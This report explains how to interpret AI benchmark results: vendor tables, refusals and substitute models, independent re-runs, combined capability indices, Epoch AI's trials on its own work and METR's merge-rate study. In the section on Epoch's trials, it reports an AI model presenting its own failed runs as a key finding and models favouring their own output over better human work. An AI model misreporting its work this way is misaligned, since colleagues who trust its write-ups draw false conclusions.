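The nine tasks can't reverse the result with either value of N, because full marks on all nine would raise Fable 5.2's score by 9(1 − s)/N, which reaches 5.5 points only if N is 67 or less. Excluding them does affect the size of the lead, particularly on the smaller set. Besides counting the nine as failures, a tester could fairly drop them for both models to compare abilities, or use the substitute's marks to compare products, since customers get the substitute's work too.

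The cost claim depends more on details that a score and a percentage omit. Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so list prices can't explain a twentyfold difference. Fable 5.2 must have used far more tokens, or had more of them billed at full price instead of the discounted rate for repeated input. It is expensive to run at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* records 275 million output tokens for a run of the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. A lower setting might cost much less and lose only a few points. A buyer would need Fable 5.2's scores at several settings to know how much cheaper GPT-6.2 Astra is for the same quality.

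### Refusals and substitute models

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos has fewer and is available to approved organisations. When Fable's safeguards block a request, another Claude model may take over. OpenAI's September table deals with this in four ways.

| Test | What the table gives for Claude Fable |
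|---|---|
| Three life-science tests | No score, because Fable refused most questions |
| HealthBench Professional | For Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable refused |
| AutomationBench | For Fable 5.1, the same 31.4% as Zapier, whose result includes steps by Claude Opus 5 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym | Scores from Mythos |

Each approach is defensible, but the results in the Fable columns come from several different systems. Artificial Analysis instead puts the information in the model's name and lists the result as "Max, Default Fallback".

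GDPx, SemiAnalysis' test of 11 fields, shows how refusals affect an overall score. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, and reports that safety filters lower both scores. For example, a model that could earn 24% in each of 11 equally weighted fields but refused every task in three of them would score 24 × 8/11, or 17.5%, overall. It would rank below a weaker model that earned 19% in every field and refused nothing.

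The researchers therefore publish another leaderboard that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where filters sometimes intervene. The November 26 version also gives partial credit in law and finance, so a model's two scores can differ for reasons unrelated to refusals. Results for single fields are easier to interpret. When GDPx launched, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity by a clear margin. Gemini 4 Neon later led in biology, probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more.

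Kan and colleagues think either leaderboard could be called correct, depending on what the reader wants to know. A security team buying a product should count a refusal as a failure, because the work won't get done. A researcher tracking what the technology can do needs scores that exclude refusals, and so does an official who wants to know how dangerous a model would be if someone got around its safeguards.

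GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that customers get. At launch, the public version refused even to write a demonstration of such an attack, so the score did not show what a security team could do with the product.

Counting refusals can also be difficult. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra, but that the model itself declines some tasks the older filters blocked. A tester who counted only blocked requests would overestimate the drop in refusals.

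### Why the tables are still useful

A company can test its model before anyone else has access, so customers have some evidence when it is released. It can also remove the safeguards, which outside testers usually can't do, and pay for tests that few others could afford. Running Claude Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index cost Artificial Analysis an average of $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task. At that price, five runs of a 500-task benchmark would cost about $66,000 for one model at one setting.

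Companies often publish far more than the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biological, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement tests, safeguards and possible threats, and it includes a change log. Most of the problems with OpenAI's September table are visible only because OpenAI described them in footnotes. A company that printed the same scores without footnotes would be less reliable, but readers would see fewer reasons to doubt it.

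Epoch AI has checked whether it can reproduce companies' published scores. For the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, it compared the published GPQA Diamond score with the average from its own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
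| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. This is good evidence against large exaggeration on GPQA Diamond, but the check could easily have missed small exaggerations. OpenAI would have had to report about 89% for GPT-5, more than four points above Epoch AI's figure, for the difference to be significant. Most of the standard error comes from the choice of questions, which was the same for both testers, so comparing results question by question could have detected much smaller gaps.

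Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that companies reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. This is only weak evidence of a small upward bias, and different prompts or settings could explain the difference.

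The check supports a narrower conclusion than the one stated. It covers only one model per company, which leaves out cases such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published score was ten points above Epoch AI's average. GPQA Diamond also needs no harness, tools or virtual machine, so two testers have far fewer ways to get different results than they would on an agent benchmark. The check also covers only the scores that companies gave their own models. Even a table of accurate scores can mislead through its choice of benchmarks, rivals and settings.

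### Outside auditors

Some critics want independent organisations to run the tests whose results companies publish at launch. In one proposal, a company would give an auditor access to a model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The auditor would run them by a standard method and commit in advance to publishing the results. If the company preferred its own harness, the auditor would report the score from that harness beside the standard one. Auditors could also run companies' private tests on rivals' models without revealing the questions.

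Outside testers can publish results on launch day, as Artificial Analysis did for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. An auditor with access to every company's models could test all the models in a table itself, so the columns would no longer come from different testers, and could apply one rule to refusals and excluded tasks. Epoch AI's results suggest that this consistency would help more than catching false scores, at least on simple exams.

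Even with an auditor, companies could still select favourable tests if they were allowed to choose, since each could request the 15 tests on which it expected to win. A short list of compulsory tests, announced before the auditor sees any model, would prevent this, but it would also give companies a strong reason to train for those tests. The auditor would therefore need to replace the tests regularly and keep some questions private.

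There are also practical objections to auditing models before release. A week may be a long time for companies competing to release models, and giving an auditor early access creates a security risk. The company might also change the model or its filters after the test, so the auditor would have to repeat some tests on the public version. An auditor that depended on one large AI company for money would have a reason to please it, so supporters suggest having several funders and no company seats on the board.

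Car makers initially attacked Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but later took part because good ratings helped to sell cars. AI companies may be slower to join a similar programme because they can already advertise their own scores. Large customers could push them by asking for audited results in contracts. More modestly, the companies could agree on one way of running each public benchmark. That would cost little and make their tables easier to compare, but readers would still have to trust that every company followed the agreement.

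### How to read a vendor table

The following steps work for a single row, such as a claim that Model X beats a rival at coding.

1. Find the exact test, its version and its scoring rule. Check that every column uses the same ones.
2. Find out who ran each column, with which harness, tools, limits and effort setting. If these differ, treat the row as a comparison of two whole systems.
3. Look for refusals, substitute models and excluded tasks. Recalculate the score with the affected tasks as failures, then with full marks. If the leader changes, the row doesn't settle which model is better.
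4. Compare the gap with the margin of error, including the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.
5. If the row mentions cost or speed, check that it comes from the same setting as the score.
6. Look up the same two models in the rival's table and in an outside tester's results. Give most weight to a lead that appears in all of them, and look for tests that one company reports and the other leaves out.

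## Independent re-runs, combined indices and trials on real work

Outside testers such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI can test every company's models the same way, keep tasks private and check the quality of the benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch AI rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and found too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

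Money limits how much independent testers can do. Artificial Analysis' main index requires 6,252 attempts for each model at each effort setting, and many of those are long agent tasks. Testers also depend on developers for access to models before launch, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms even with developers that don't fund them. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, adds that developers know much more about raising scores than about creating a meaningful test at the frontier.

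### Nine tests in one average

Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%.

| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | Runs per task | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | No |
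| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hardest problems | 10% | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | No |

Private tests make up 60% of the index's weight. AA-Omniscience makes up 15%, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding false answers. A model with a 59% hallucination rate, which GPT-6.2 Astra had in November, gets about two of those last five points.

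How much each task contributes to the index depends on its benchmark's weight and number of tasks. One Terminal-Bench-Science task contributes up to 15/70, or 0.21 index points, which is 21 times as much as the 0.01 points for one HLE-Diamond question.

Equal weights for the four categories are easy to understand, but nothing about the tests makes them the right weights. Suppose two models have these invented scores:

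| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Equal weights | Weights of 20, 30, 30 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 55 | 53 |
| Model Y | 52 | 58 | 50 | 56 | 54 | 54 |

Moving five percentage points of weight from each of the outer categories to coding and science turns X's one-point lead into a one-point deficit. But a model that leads in every category will lead with any weights.

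Changing the tests can have a larger effect. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on an old version of the index, but the two tied at 53 on the version current that September. Many published comparisons still used the old figures. Neither model had become worse, so reports of an index score should include its version number, as they should for a benchmark score.

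Small leads can also be due to chance. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is roughly three index points by Miller's formula, assuming an even spread of difficulty, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' chances on each task, and pass-or-fail grading on AA-Briefcase. Gemini 4 Neon's lead of 61 to 60 over Gemini 4 Carbon is well within that margin.

### A scale fitted to 41 benchmarks

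Averaging benchmark scores works only if every model has been run on every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this requirement by estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together, from whatever scores exist. Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks to calculate the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory, a way for examiners to compare students who sat different exams.

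The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR fits the same kind of curve to get its time horizons, but it measures difficulty by how long people take to do the tasks, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

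Suppose Model A scores 80% on Test 1 and Model B scores 50%. On Test 2, Model B scores 80% and Model C scores 50%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, a score of 50% puts a model level with the test's difficulty, and a score of 80% puts it ln 4/0.1, or about 14 points, above. A is therefore 14 points above B, and B is 14 points above C. The fit puts A 28 points above C, although they never took the same test, and predicts that A would score 94% on Test 2.

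With real data, the slopes are also unknown and the results don't agree perfectly, so a computer searches for combinations of capability, difficulty and slope that make all the recorded scores plausible. Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian version of this fit on November 4, 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. This version produces a range of plausible values for each model, and the published ECI is the mean, with a 90% interval. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

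The formula also shows why a saturated test reveals little about ability. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Putting four capabilities into the formula gives these expected scores:

| ECI | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
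| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 149 | 68% | 57% |
| 165 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 169 | 99.3% | 86.9% |

When a model's ECI score is near ARC-AGI's difficulty, a four-point increase in ECI raises its ARC-AGI score by 20 percentage points. An increase from 165 to 169 raises it by less than one point, so one wrong answer key in a hundred questions could hide the difference. WeirdML has a shallower slope, so it still separates models at 165 and 169 by about four percentage points. Scores near zero are as uninformative as scores near 100%, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts benchmarks on a common scale.

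Benchmark designers face the same problem. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that 1,000 questions of equal difficulty measure ability precisely, but only within a narrow range. Varying the difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the measurement there noisier.

### What the fitted scale leaves open

The ECI has weaknesses that a plain average of a tester's own results avoids. Some of its scores come from announcements by companies, which may have picked favourable tests. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own runs and with independent leaderboards, which also report unfavourable results. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. If so, the index would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

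New data can also change old scores. Lee lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart gave them 169 and 166 in October. A comparison should therefore use scores for both models from the same day.

A single scale can't represent a model that is strong in one field and weak in another. For example, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises the related objection that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It proposes giving each test-taker four ability scores instead of one.

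The size of an ECI point also depends partly on the method. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the intervals. This matters most for claims that progress is speeding up, because stretching part of the scale would change the slope of the trend, though not the order of the models. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. As a rough conversion, it says that five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. By that rule, October's three-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 would mean a time horizon about 1.5 times as long.

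### Six models try Epoch AI's own work

Both indices combine benchmark scores, so neither can show how well those scores predict performance in a job. Epoch AI has tried to find out by giving models its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher there gave agents three tasks from the job, and they failed all three. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the copy's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, and after giving about forty comments the researcher would still have preferred to rewrite it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a publishing system but invented the footnotes.

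Epoch AI then turned this into a regular trial. For the October round, staff chose 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would have, and had one attempt at each task without human help. A model's score was the share of the criteria for an employee's work that it met, so 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

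*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, published on November 17. Epoch AI again tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against its standard for employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

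As with any mean rubric score, the criteria a model meets may be the easy ones. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A colleague who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, no matter how many other criteria the write-up met.

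The result that no model met the standard on any task also partly reflects which tasks were included. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look out of reach. The number of tasks Epoch AI has handed over to models would be a useful second measure.

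The trial covers one employer, and few others do the same mix of research, design and data work. It also has few tasks. With only 11, as in October, luck would be an unlikely explanation for a 17-point gap if the difference between the two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, but a plausible one if it varied by 30. Epoch AI also set the standard and judged the work itself. Its staff know what they need from a colleague, but they might judge a model's work differently from a person's, especially if the model could replace them. Another employer might get a different ranking. Kan and colleagues, for example, put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 on the 206 tasks in GDPx, though they call Astra bad at software engineering.

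### Code that passes but would not be merged

METR studied a narrower gap between benchmarks and real work, with better controls, in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). In a real project, a repair that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would still be submitted as a pull request, and the maintainers would decide whether to merge it into the main code. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 had passed the tests.

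The maintainers didn't know who wrote each change. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much reviewers' judgement varies. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. In METR's summary, roughly half of the changes that pass the tests are unfit to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the fault. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did.

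The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they do both, the adjusted rates are too high. These problems cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence, since METR found it in all three projects.

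METR also checked for the opposite mistake, tests that reject good work. There was only one such case among the 27 tasks where maintainers looked at failed changes. That is a much lower rate than OpenAI's audit found among the tasks that o3 struggled with, but 27 tasks are too few for a precise figure.

The study gives little evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and merge rates is widening. Merge rates rose more slowly than benchmark scores by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

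METR gave the agents no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, which made the comparison harder on them than real work would be, but it also asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made it easier. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

### Predicting usefulness from a score

The gap between benchmark scores and usable work varies. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other software projects. The model passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff judged none of the 15 changes they reviewed ready to merge. In this study, the reviewers did count missing tests and documentation, and the human-written changes were much larger, averaging over 500 lines against about 17 in the later study. The gap therefore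 depends on how much of the job the benchmark leaves ungraded and how strict the employer is about the ungraded part.

Large benchmark differences between models carry over to real work better than small ones. In METR's maintainer study, newer Claude models generally did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both measures. In Epoch AI's October trial, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, while the leading closed models did best on those tasks. But the order of the top models on the ECI was a poor guide to their order on real work. GPT-6 Astra was three ECI points ahead of Fable 5.1 in October and tied with it on Epoch AI's work. A month later, their successors tied on the index and finished 17 points apart on the work. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new model had gained 17 points over its predecessor and OpenAI's had gained none.

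A model can still be useful when its work falls short of an employer's standard. Four of the changes in METR's smaller study had passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make such a change fit to merge. The tasks had taken the original maintainers 1.3 hours on average. This suggests a large time saving, but the estimate is rough and leaves out the time spent writing instructions and discarding failed attempts. In a separate trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they used AI. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

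An employer who wants to know whether a model saves time would have to measure the total time to an accepted result, including review and correction, with and without the model. METR suggests a similar study for code. Repeating the comparison with several models would also show whether a higher benchmark score predicts a larger saving, which neither Epoch AI's rubric nor METR's merge rates measure directly.
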